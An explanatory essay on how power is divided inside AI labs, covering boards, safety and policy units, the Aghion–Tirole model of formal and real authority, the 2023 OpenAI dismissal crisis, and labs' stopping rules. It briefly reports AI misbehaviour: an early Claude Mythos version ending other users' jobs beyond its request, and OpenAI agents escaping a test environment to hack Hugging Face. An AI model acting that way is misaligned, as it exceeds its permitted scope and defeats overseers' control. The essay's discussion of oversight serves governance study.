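# Internal power at AI labs: executives, parallel teams, and the position of safety and policy staff

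## The units of an AI lab and the decisions they share

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains some of the most capable AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are parts of larger companies, so their heads answer to chief executives who also oversee other businesses. All four labs employ some people to build and sell models, and others to find out whether the models are dangerous and limit the harm they could do.

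Internal power at a lab means the ability to affect whether the company trains a model, who may use it, and on what terms. The power of safety and policy staff depends a lot on which decisions they take part in and how early they hear of a plan.

### From the board down

A lab's board of directors is its highest authority and exerts power mainly by appointing and dismissing the chief executive. Anthropic's arrangement is more elaborate than most, and its details became public in October 2026 when the company filed for a stock-market listing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance investors' interests with a wider public good. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, an independent trust will control a majority of the board seats, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on shareholder proposals generally and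 on the election of the remaining directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* interprets the prospectus as giving the trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei; the trust would have to work through the directors it elects and can remove. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the same filing that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave, since they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

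Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. At the time of the filing, its two members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A director whose main job is elsewhere probably learns about a new model mostly from what executives report.

The chief executive, a small group of other executives, and the units are below the board. Research designs and trains the models. Infrastructure obtains the chips and keeps them running, and product turns the models into paid products. Safety staff test models and try to make them behave well. Security protects the company's systems, especially the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and which a thief could copy. Policy staff handle the rules the lab sets for customers and the rules governments set for the lab. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the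 end of September 2026, according to thezvi's reading of the filing.

Charts of these units go out of date quickly. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that OpenAI lost its second-in-command, its former operating chief and its revenue chief within about a month in 2026, and that the heads of ethics and of safety systems and the chief futurist left at around the same time. Meanwhile, Greg Brockman, a co-founder who had spent the previous year on computing and building models, was involved at every level of the company, according to an unnamed source.

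### Line and staff

Organisations sort their units into line and staff, words that come from armies. A line unit makes the product; at a lab that means chiefly research, infrastructure and product. A staff unit advises, checks or supports the line, as safety evaluation, policy and legal do. (The usage is confusing, because in everyday speech everyone at a company is "staff". "Safety staff" just means people who do safety work.)

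The difference matters because the line units will produce a model to ship if they just carry on with their work. A staff unit that does the same will produce a report, which changes nothing unless someone who controls the schedule acts on it.

Safety work falls only partly on the staff side. A team that builds a chatbot's filter is making part of the product, and it has a slot in the launch plan like any other engineering team. Test results can also feed straight into training. A system card is the safety document that a lab publishes about a model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the company adjusted the training at several points because earlier versions had behaved recklessly. Reporting lines blur the boundary further. In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving, and the role was going to an executive in charge of both research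 and safety (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). People disagree about whether such a merger strengthens or weakens the checking.

### Kinds of safety work and kinds of policy staff

Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers intend, and look for signs that it does not. For Mythos Preview, this work included experts reading hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand, and researchers examining the model's internal activity for evidence that, when it broke rules, it represented its actions as rule-breaking.

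Dangerous-capability evaluations test for the worst that a model could do or help someone do. In its biology tests, Anthropic had experts compare the model's help with that of sources and specialists of varying quality. It also ran a trial in which biology PhD graduates used the model to construct catastrophe scenarios. All the plans they produced had critical shortcomings, which Anthropic counted as evidence that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons.

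Safeguards limit what users can get out of a model. The main tool is the classifier, a program that screens requests and answers and blocks some of them. A safeguards team may also pay people who report ways to get past the classifier, and may have procedures for fixing those gaps quickly.

Alignment tests and capability tests can support different release decisions for the same model. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date by essentially every measure it had, but withheld it from general release, largely because tests showed it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. A lab with a good alignment team but nobody testing for cyber skills could easily have released it.

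Policy staff also fall into several groups. Usage and product policy staff write the rules for customers. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, lists forbidden uses and sets requirements for high-risk ones. Policy researchers study how AI affects jobs, law and security, while government-affairs staff deal with legislators and officials. Anthropic has separate heads for research and government affairs. Co-founder Jack Clark leads the Anthropic Institute, which does the research, and Sarah Heck leads the Public Policy team, whose concerns, according to Anthropic, include export controls, energy costs, infrastructure and model transparency.

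A unit's name is a poor guide to the work it does. The Institute took in the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of their capabilities, so work that most people would call safety is done inside a policy-research unit. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the Institute at around 30 people. That is roughly half a percent of Anthropic's headcount some months later, although a unit led by a co-founder may well have more influence than its size suggests.

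### The decisions at stake

The largest single commitment is starting a training run, which ties up chips and people for a long time. *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist, put the cost of training one model at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. He thinks researchers have unusual leverage over their employers, but concedes that the leaders control those budgets. A lab can also stop a run partway. Anthropic wrote that its risk assessments inform decisions about how and whether to continue training.

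Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the lab before or without public release. Engineers use new models for coding and experiments, often giving them access to the company's systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argued that the most advanced future systems would be used first inside the companies developing them, and that governance for this stage appeared to be absent. It is easy to overlook that internal deployment is a decision. Anthropic, for example, says its dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to find catastrophic risks before it releases a model, but its engineers may have used the model for weeks by then.

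A lab can release a model to selected users without making it public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited number of partners that maintain important software, for defensive cybersecurity only. It stated that this restriction did not stem from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. (A safety framework is a lab's published policy tying dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and to named decision-makers.) The company could have released the model more widely under that policy but used its own judgment to limit access.

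Labs also decide what to publish. A finding about how a model fails may help safety researchers elsewhere, but it may also help a competitor or an attacker, or embarrass the company.

Another shared decision is how to divide computing power and staff among the units. It isn't tied to a launch date and attracts little notice, but it affects the other decisions because an evaluation team without computing power cannot run its tests.

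### One model from plan to release

At Tarn, an invented lab, the head of research wants to train a model, Tarn-4, on 40,000 chips for three months. She settles the plan with the chief executive and the head of infrastructure. The head of safety hears of it at the next weekly meeting, after the infrastructure team has reserved the chips, so the safety staff are informed at this stage but not consulted. They can ask for chips for their own experiments, and the chief executive gives them half the number they request.

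Once training starts, the evaluation team takes a snapshot (a saved copy of the unfinished model) every two weeks and *measures* what it can do. In week six, the scores for breaking into computer systems jump. The team writes a memo *advising* the head of research to pause until the security group has looked at the result. She reads it and talks to two of the people who wrote it. She then continues training and promises extra tests at the end, without anyone having broken a rule.

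Tarn's engineers now want to use the model for their own coding. The alignment team first gets one day with it, *measures* it again, and *advises* that internal use can go ahead as long as the company logs everything the model does. The head of research, who makes the decision, agrees.

Anthropic introduced a step much like this one for Mythos Preview in February 2026. For 24 hours it restricted the model to a small testing group. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) ran about a dozen assessments in parallel and combined the results into a single recommendation to proceed. Research leadership reviewed it and lifted the restriction. Anthropic later reported that the 24-hour review had missed the most concerning behaviour, which was found only during monitored internal use. In one incident, a researcher asked an early version to end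 a single evaluation job, and it also ended every other user's similar jobs. Safety staff had a formal place in the process, but a day was too short for their assessments to catch the most important problems.

As release approaches at Tarn, the evaluation team writes up its final results, and a risk officer named in the safety framework determines how dangerous the model is. Similarly, at Anthropic, experts document their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination of what the findings mean for the company's published risk assessment. The decision to release is a separate, later step, which at Tarn belongs to the chief executive.

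Unlike in the earlier decisions, safety staff have some authority here. The safeguards team sets how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it, within a limit the product team has negotiated on how many harmless requests the filter may refuse. Usage-policy staff write the customer rules, and government-affairs staff brief officials about a launch date that the product team picked. Finally, the evaluation team drafts the system card and the lawyers edit it. The evaluators can only advise on the final wording, which the head of research signs off.

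Real labs differ in who controls each step, and Tarn is not evidence about any of them. But the timing problem is general, because a lab commits most of the money before it has a model to measure.

### What outsiders can find out

Company documents, such as safety frameworks and system cards, give the most detail. The people who wrote them had access to the facts but also chose what to include. These documents are almost the only source on internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that outsiders see no sign of a lab's use of its own models and learn about it only when the company chooses to disclose it. Admissions that go against a company's own interest, like Anthropic's about its 24-hour window, deserve more weight than the reassurances around them.

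Court exhibits are mostly emails, messages and sworn testimony. They are useful because people wrote many of them for colleagues, not the public, and had to hand them over. But lawyers pick exhibits to win a case, so a thread may begin halfway through an argument. The events may also be years old by the time outsiders read about them.

Securities filings are good evidence on votes, shares and board seats, because a company that misstates facts in one risks legal liability. They are worse evidence on attitudes, because lawyers list every risk they can think of while the company is trying to sell shares. So Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit noted, while thezvi found that the same filing played down the danger of the technology and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Some filings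 also stay confidential for months. OpenAI submitted its own confidentially in June 2026, which lets regulators review the figures before the public sees them, as Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* explained.

Leaked memos and unnamed insiders provide information sooner, and they sometimes contradict the official line. But leakers usually want something, and most readers get the story at second or third hand, without the surrounding messages. For example, Axios' account of the OpenAI departures includes two explanations that both suit the people who remained. One unnamed source called the departures an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders, and Brockman publicly presented them as a change of corporate focus.

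Letters from departing employees are slanted the opposite way. The writers saw events themselves and sign their names, but contented colleagues seldom write such letters, and people who leave may be bound by confidentiality terms or about to join a competitor. The Brookings commentary mentions people who resigned after finding that they could not affect their company's direction, and others who left OpenAI to found rival labs. An account from someone in either group is good evidence of what that person asked for and what answer they got, but much weaker evidence of why the executives refused, which the writer may never have learned.

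## Formal authority and real authority

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, while real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds that right. At Tarn, an invented lab, the chief executive has formal authority to release a model. If the chief executive signs whatever the head of research proposes, the head of research in effect has real authority over releases.

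The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a mathematical model of the distinction. They start by noting that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often approve whatever the divisions send up. The sociologist Max Weber had noted that officials can control much of a bureaucracy without owning any of it. Like Weber, Aghion and Tirole trace this kind of control to information that subordinates have and their superiors lack.

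### The Aghion–Tirole model

The model has a principal, who holds the right to choose a project, and an agent, who looks into the options for her. They could be a board and its management, or a chief executive and a division manager. There are at least three possible projects, and they all look alike at the start. Some are bad enough that a person who knows nothing about them would rather choose none than pick one blindly.

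Both then try to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e, and whoever succeeds learns the value of every project. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, since it is worth something to her and a blind choice could be a disaster. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The agent's recommendation therefore determines which project is chosen with probability (1 − E)e, which is his real authority.

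Suppose e = 0.6. If the principal seldom investigates and E = 0.2, the agent's real authority is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If she investigates more and E rises to 0.7, his real authority drops to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Her formal authority is the same in both cases.

How much she loses by deferring to him depends on how far their interests agree. Let B be the principal's profit from her favourite project, and b the agent's private benefit from his (better career prospects, say, or an easier job). If his favourite goes ahead, she expects αB. If hers does, he expects βb. The congruence parameters α and β are greater than 0 and at most 1, and a value of 1 means that the other party's choice is as good as one's own. Before the cost of effort, the expected payoffs are:

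- principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB
- agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb

The agent's effort falls as E rises because he gains less from it. His effort increases e, which helps him only when the principal is uninformed, so an extra unit of e is worth (1 − E)b to him. That is 0.8b when E = 0.2 and 0.3b when E = 0.7. Each further unit takes more effort than the last, so he stops sooner when the reward is smaller.

The figure of 0.18 understated the drop because it held e fixed at 0.6. If b = 1 and effort reduces the agent's payoff by (2/3)e², a formula chosen for illustration, he picks e = 0.6 when E is 0.2 but e = 0.225 when E is 0.7, and his real authority falls to about 0.07. His reduced effort also lowers the principal's expected payoff, because it is now more likely that neither of them finds a project. If her favourite project is worth 100 to her and α = 0.5, she loses almost 6.

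The principal could restore the agent's effort by giving him the formal right to decide. An informed agent would then get his favourite project every time, and the value to him of an extra unit of e would become (1 − βE)b. With β = 0.5 and E = 0.7, that is 0.65b, more than double what it was. But the principal could no longer stop a project she dislikes. So Aghion and Tirole expect principals to delegate decisions that matter little to them or that they trust the agent to make, and to keep the rest.

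The model also explains why an agent might hide information. Suppose the agent knows something that would make the principal's own investigation easier. If she becomes informed, he gets βb. If she stays uninformed, he gets his preferred option whenever he is informed, which is worth eb on average. He therefore gains from telling her only if β is greater than e. An agent with e = 0.6 and β = 0.4 would keep quiet. The more likely an agent is to be informed, the more he must agree with the principal before he gains from telling her.

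Control also shifts to the agent when the principal is overloaded or has to decide quickly, because the principal then investigates each matter less. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the finished annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it.

The model's assumption that ignorance leads to inaction fits AI labs badly. At a lab, the release schedule keeps running while nobody knows whether an AI model is dangerous, so (1 − E)e better describes the power of a head of research who proposes a launch than that of an evaluator who proposes a delay. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote how an uninformed principal can still use her right to decide. If one project would harm her and the agent can prove which ones would not, she can refuse to approve anything until he does so. A board could likewise withhold permission for a release until it had evidence against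 the worst dangers, though this works only if directors can check the evidence.

### What OpenAI's directors knew

In 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. In the model's terms, the board was the principal and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was its agent, although he also sat on the board. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as Time explained in 2024, and Altman had helped design that arrangement. They could dismiss him even if it cost investors a great deal.

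The other directors were Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Toner has said that the directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, according to Hetzner (2024), *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* reports that Shivon Zilis, a director when ChatGPT launched, testified in 2026 that the board had voiced extreme concern about the lack of communication over the launch.

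*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives more examples. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were also surprised to discover that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

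Senior managers had similar complaints. Mira Murati testified that when she was chief technology officer, Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed releases. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

Most of this comes from people who had fallen out with Altman, and Murati now runs a rival AI company. But she spoke under oath, and records of the committee's approvals could confirm or refute the GPT-4 example.

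If these accounts are right, E was low at OpenAI, partly because the agent kept it low. Haste may also explain some of it. In a January 2026 interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF (*Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*), Toner took the ChatGPT episode as a sign of how fast these companies make decisions under competitive pressure.

The directors became better informed through other people in the company. Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence about Altman (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). The evidence came to some seventy pages of internal messages and personnel documents. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi, citing a New Yorker investigation, wrote that Sutskever sent them as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. In the model, the principal either investigates by herself or listens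 to the one agent whose project is in question, so she cannot learn from others in the organization as the directors did.

### The dismissal and its reversal

The board voted to dismiss Altman on 16 November 2023. Fortune (2023) reported, from Brockman's account, that Altman joined a video meeting at noon the next day with all the directors except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was being dismissed. The board removed Brockman as chairman but wanted to keep him as president, and Brockman resigned within hours.

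*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reconstructs what followed. The board named Murati interim chief executive. According to Brockman, she was the only member of the management team who had known in advance. By Saturday, unnamed sources were saying that the board wanted both men back because of pressure from investors and employees. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch.

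On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research lab there. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, including Murati, signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. By Wednesday, Altman was chief executive again.

The board got concessions in return. Altman agreed to an outside investigation, and neither he nor Brockman had a seat on the new board, though Altman later regained his. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor as chair, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal who stayed.

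### What staff, Microsoft and investors controlled

None of these groups had the right to overrule the board. But the employees could withhold their labour, and without its researchers and engineers a lab has mostly computers and contracts left. One engineer threatening to leave would have achieved little, but about 95% of the staff made the threat together and could have emptied the company. A public list of names let each of them see that the others would leave too.

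The motives of the employees who signed the letter are harder to establish. They accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI, and rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast on safety. Time pointed out that they also held valuable equity in the company, which was valued at over $80 billion. An employee could sincerely believe that the board had blundered and also want to protect that equity.

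Microsoft was the employees' alternative to OpenAI. It had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but heard of the dismissal only at the last minute, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*, a summary of the New Yorker investigation. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for every OpenAI employee, which made their threat to leave much more credible. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also said the company remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI, so Microsoft could expect to keep working with the employees however the dispute ended.

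Venture capitalists also pressured the board. They could not vote the directors out, but they could presumably refuse OpenAI more money. It is unclear how much their calls added to the employees' threat, because investors and employees wanted the same outcome and acted within the same few days.

Altman could bring all these people together, and he set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco. His phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. He maintains that he was at first ready to accept his dismissal and that others talked him into fighting it, but thezvi found this claim hard to reconcile with the New Yorker's account. Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

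The board weakened its own position by being reluctant to say why it had dismissed Altman. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without examples. In the model's terms, the staff were uninformed as well, and they sided with the person they trusted. Publishing Sutskever's evidence might have changed some minds, but it might also have exposed the people who had supplied it.

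### Disputed reasons for the dismissal

The board's public statement accused Altman of being "not consistently candid" with it. In video testimony for *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose, Toner said there was no single cause. She described a pattern in Altman's behaviour that concerned his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). One of Sutskever's documents began with the word "Lying", and he alleged that Altman had offered the same job to two people. BGR reported that Toner and McCauley had already written in *The Economist* that several senior leaders came to the board with "grave concerns" and described "a toxic culture of lying".

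The company described the dismissal in milder terms. It told staff in an internal memo soon afterward that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance, and Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, according to *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. Altman testified in 2026 that he considers himself honest and trustworthy. When questioned about the directors' accusations, he mostly said he was not aware of them or asked the lawyer to point to specific testimony.

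Shear's statement and Toner's are compatible, because directors can stop believing what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews without disagreeing with him about any particular model. An unnamed source cited by Fan and Nguyen instead says that Altman and Brockman favoured commercial growth while Sutskever and his allies favoured the nonprofit mission. That may describe the background, but it does not explain the specific complaints about false or missing information.

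The law firm WilmerHale then investigated. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the former board, and had concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. Nobody released a written report. Techzine reported that six people involved in the inquiry said it seemed designed to limit transparency. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell whether the investigators found the accusations false, or true but not grounds for removal.

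The trial produced more evidence about the dismissal. Jurors saw a message in which Altman asked Murati during the crisis whether things were "directionally good or bad", and her answer, "Sam this is very bad." Musk runs a competing AI company and wanted Altman removed, so his lawyers had reason to choose unflattering exhibits. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, not the dismissal, so the verdict does not show whether the directors' complaints were true.

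### What the model leaves out

The Aghion–Tirole model explains the years before the crisis fairly well but explains the crisis itself badly. In the model, an informed principal gets her way. By November 2023 the directors knew enough to decide, and they used their right to overrule the agent, but they did not prevail.

One reason is that nobody in the model threatens to leave. Aghion and Tirole say the model needs no exit option because, under their assumptions, the principal's choice always leaves the agent at least as well off as having no project. They add that quitting would naturally become part of the model if the principal's choice could badly hurt the agent. At OpenAI, hundreds of employees thought the board's choice would hurt them, and they had somewhere else to go.

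Aghion and Tirole come closer with an extension they call contingent delegation. The agent acts without asking, and the principal can step in afterwards at a cost, c, which she does only if she gains more than c. Suppose OpenAI's directors valued a new chief executive at 10 and expected the disruption to cost 4. Dismissing Altman would then make sense. If the staff's threat raised the cost to 50, it would make sense to take him back. In the model, the principal knows c before she acts, but at OpenAI, employees and Microsoft raised it over the weekend, after the directors had dismissed Altman.

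If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have kept building the same kind of AI at a company over which the nonprofit's directors had no rights. Even a director who cared only about safety, and not about OpenAI's valuation, would therefore have had a reason to give way to the threat.

The model also leaves out outside owners. It allows for several principals, but Microsoft was not formally one of OpenAI's principals, and it affected the outcome by making an offer to the agents. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Time reported that part of his reasoning was that even the directors chosen by Anthropic's independent trust owe duties to its stockholders, and so could probably not do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board did. Those duties reassure investors, but they also give the trust's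 directors less freedom to put safety first.

Aghion and Tirole mention dependence on particular people only in a footnote, where they concede that who gets their way may also depend on bargaining power or on the organisation's wish to keep key personnel. In their model, any competent agent could fill the role. OpenAI's staff and main investor did not regard Altman as replaceable. The board appointed a respected colleague as interim chief executive, but this did not change their view, especially once she had signed the letter herself.

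Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, reject another part of the model, arguing that the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top and any delegation is informal. If they are right, a safety officer's right to block a release is a promise from the chief executive, and is only as reliable as the executive's reasons for keeping it. The events at OpenAI suggest that rights at the top can also be fragile when employees refuse to accept a decision.

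### Toner's case against relying on one person

In 2026 Toner argued that safety cannot rest on trust in one person. She told SRF that OpenAI's directors could not do their job without trusting the chief executive, because they were not getting the information they needed. She wanted companies to disclose how they make decisions and which risks they see, and to let independent auditors test their systems and check whether the companies do what they claim. According to CSET, the Georgetown research centre where she works, an attack by AI agents on the model-hosting company Hugging Face prompted her to argue in a later Fortune op-ed that oversight must also cover the systems companies use internally.

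Altman testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because they believed no one person should be in charge of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities in every field. He also recalled distrusting Musk's promise to give up control over time because, in his experience, leaders of successful companies rarely do. That reasoning also applies to Altman as the head of OpenAI.

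Toner's remedies are less certain to work. Auditors would raise E, but a lack of information was only part of the board's problem in 2023. The directors had Sutskever's evidence and still lost, because employees threatened to leave. An auditor's report might have persuaded some employees not to sign the letter, but it would not have removed the threat. Government regulation offers an answer, since a regulator does not depend on a lab's staff continuing to work there. Toner and McCauley wrote in 2024 that governments must play an active role because self-regulation is unenforceable under the pressure of enormous profits.

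Auditors may also end up relying on the people they audit. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of the four, Apollo Research, cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

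Executive discretion can also be useful, and it kept Claude Mythos Preview from a wider release. Closer checking can make people less forthcoming, as the principal-agent model predicts when the agent's aims differ from the principal's. But executives who are free to be stricter than the rules may also be free to be laxer. OpenAI's directors found out whether their chief executive was strict or lax only after his colleagues had spent months collecting his messages.

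## Written rights to stop training or release

A decision right is a written rule about who proposes, decides, overrules or must be consulted. In 2023 OpenAI's directors used the strongest one available, the right to dismiss the chief executive, but the dismissal did not last. Most decisions about models never reach a board. They depend on the rules in a lab's safety framework, where a safety team would check whether it can stop training or a release.

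Stopping rules are common in AI labs' safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model-testing organisation METR, lists commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. But the person who decides whether this has happened usually also wants the model to go ahead.

### Veto, advice and escalation

A veto lets its holder stop a decision until they agree to it. A right to advise requires the decider to hear the holder's opinion, but the decider can reject it. A right to escalate lets the holder take the matter to someone who can reverse the decision.

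Suppose Tarn, the invented lab, plans to release a model on Tuesday and its head of safety wants two more weeks of tests. A veto lets her delay the release. A right to advise lets her send the chief executive a memo on Monday, but the release may go ahead anyway. A right to escalate lets her write to the board's safety committee, but it next meets on Thursday, when customers already have the model. Escalation therefore does little good unless the release has to wait for the committee's answer or the committee can undo the release. A company can undo a release by switching off the model if it runs on the company's own servers, but not if other people have downloaded the weights.

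Labs have a reason to grant few vetoes. A head of safety will certainly be blamed for approving a dangerous model but may never learn that a model she blocked was harmless, so she may block too many. A chief executive who expects this could also appoint someone more pliable, and the veto would then offer no protection.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical." A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

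The main advisory body is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. It first receives a report on what a model can do. It can then find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. After a second report, on the safeguards, the group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. Its recommendations go to the chief executive or a designee, who makes all the final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

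OpenAI made clear that the group can advise but not veto. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members, for one-year terms, and the chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership could therefore remove a stubborn member by not reappointing them when their term ends.

The group itself has the final say on whether the framework covers a model in doubtful cases, and it approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI also commits to documenting the group's reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. These provisions may matter because an executive who rejects the group's advice leaves a record that colleagues can ask to see.

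The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. It can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision if necessary. The framework's decision-making rules don't require a release to wait for the committee, so its members need to hear about any disagreement early.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California strengthened the committee's position in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under conditions that Delaware's attorney general announced, the committee stayed with the nonprofit and could require safety measures, including halting a release, even one that OpenAI's own thresholds would permit. On safety questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. The Foundation appoints and can remove those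 directors, who can dismiss the chief executive.

The committee therefore has something close to a veto over releases, but its composition and limited information are weaknesses. At the time of the conversion, everyone on the Foundation's board, including Sam Altman, also sat on the corporation's board, except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Like the directors in 2023, the committee probably depends on executives for much of its information.

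The chief executive also has the final say on changes to the framework. As with releases, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and leadership decides. The framework already lets leadership lower OpenAI's requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI's safeguards stay stricter than the competitor's.

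### Anthropic's rules

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to decide jointly whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Read literally, this gave the officer a veto, but it would have been hard to use because the officer worked for the chief executive.

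The version that took effect in February 2026 weakened the stopping rule. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Under such a rule, a safety officer who wants a pause has to show both that the model warrants one and that the company has a significant lead, and executives know far more about the competition than the safety officer does.

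The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, will appoint most of the company's board but has no known right to stop a training run or a release. If its members thought Amodei was being reckless, they could act only through the board, which could take weeks. The founders and employees can overrule the trust with their combined votes, and they would be the most likely to side with him in a crisis like OpenAI's.

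| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Evaluation teams and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive, jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer under the policy in force until February 2026 |
| Who hears of it | Safety and Security Committee | Board and trust, under the same earlier policy |
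| Who can overrule | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | The board |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The corporation's directors, whom the Foundation appoints | The board, most of which the trust will elect |

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind left it to corporate governance bodies, such as its internal safety councils, to approve safety plans for dangerous models. On paper, this is closer to a veto than OpenAI's arrangement, because a council approves the plan instead of advising on it. However, the councils consist of Google's own people, and Alphabet's chief executive and board outrank them.

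Meta's framework of the same year gave release decisions to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. xAI's framework made named "risk owners" responsible for particular risks, but this did not establish who could stop a launch.

Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Their directors cannot realistically dismiss them. A safety committee at either company can therefore stop training or a release only by persuading Zuckerberg or Musk, whatever powers its charter gives it.

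### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and later let individual tasks resume after assessing them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

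A second problem appeared in early August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited both problems as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards.

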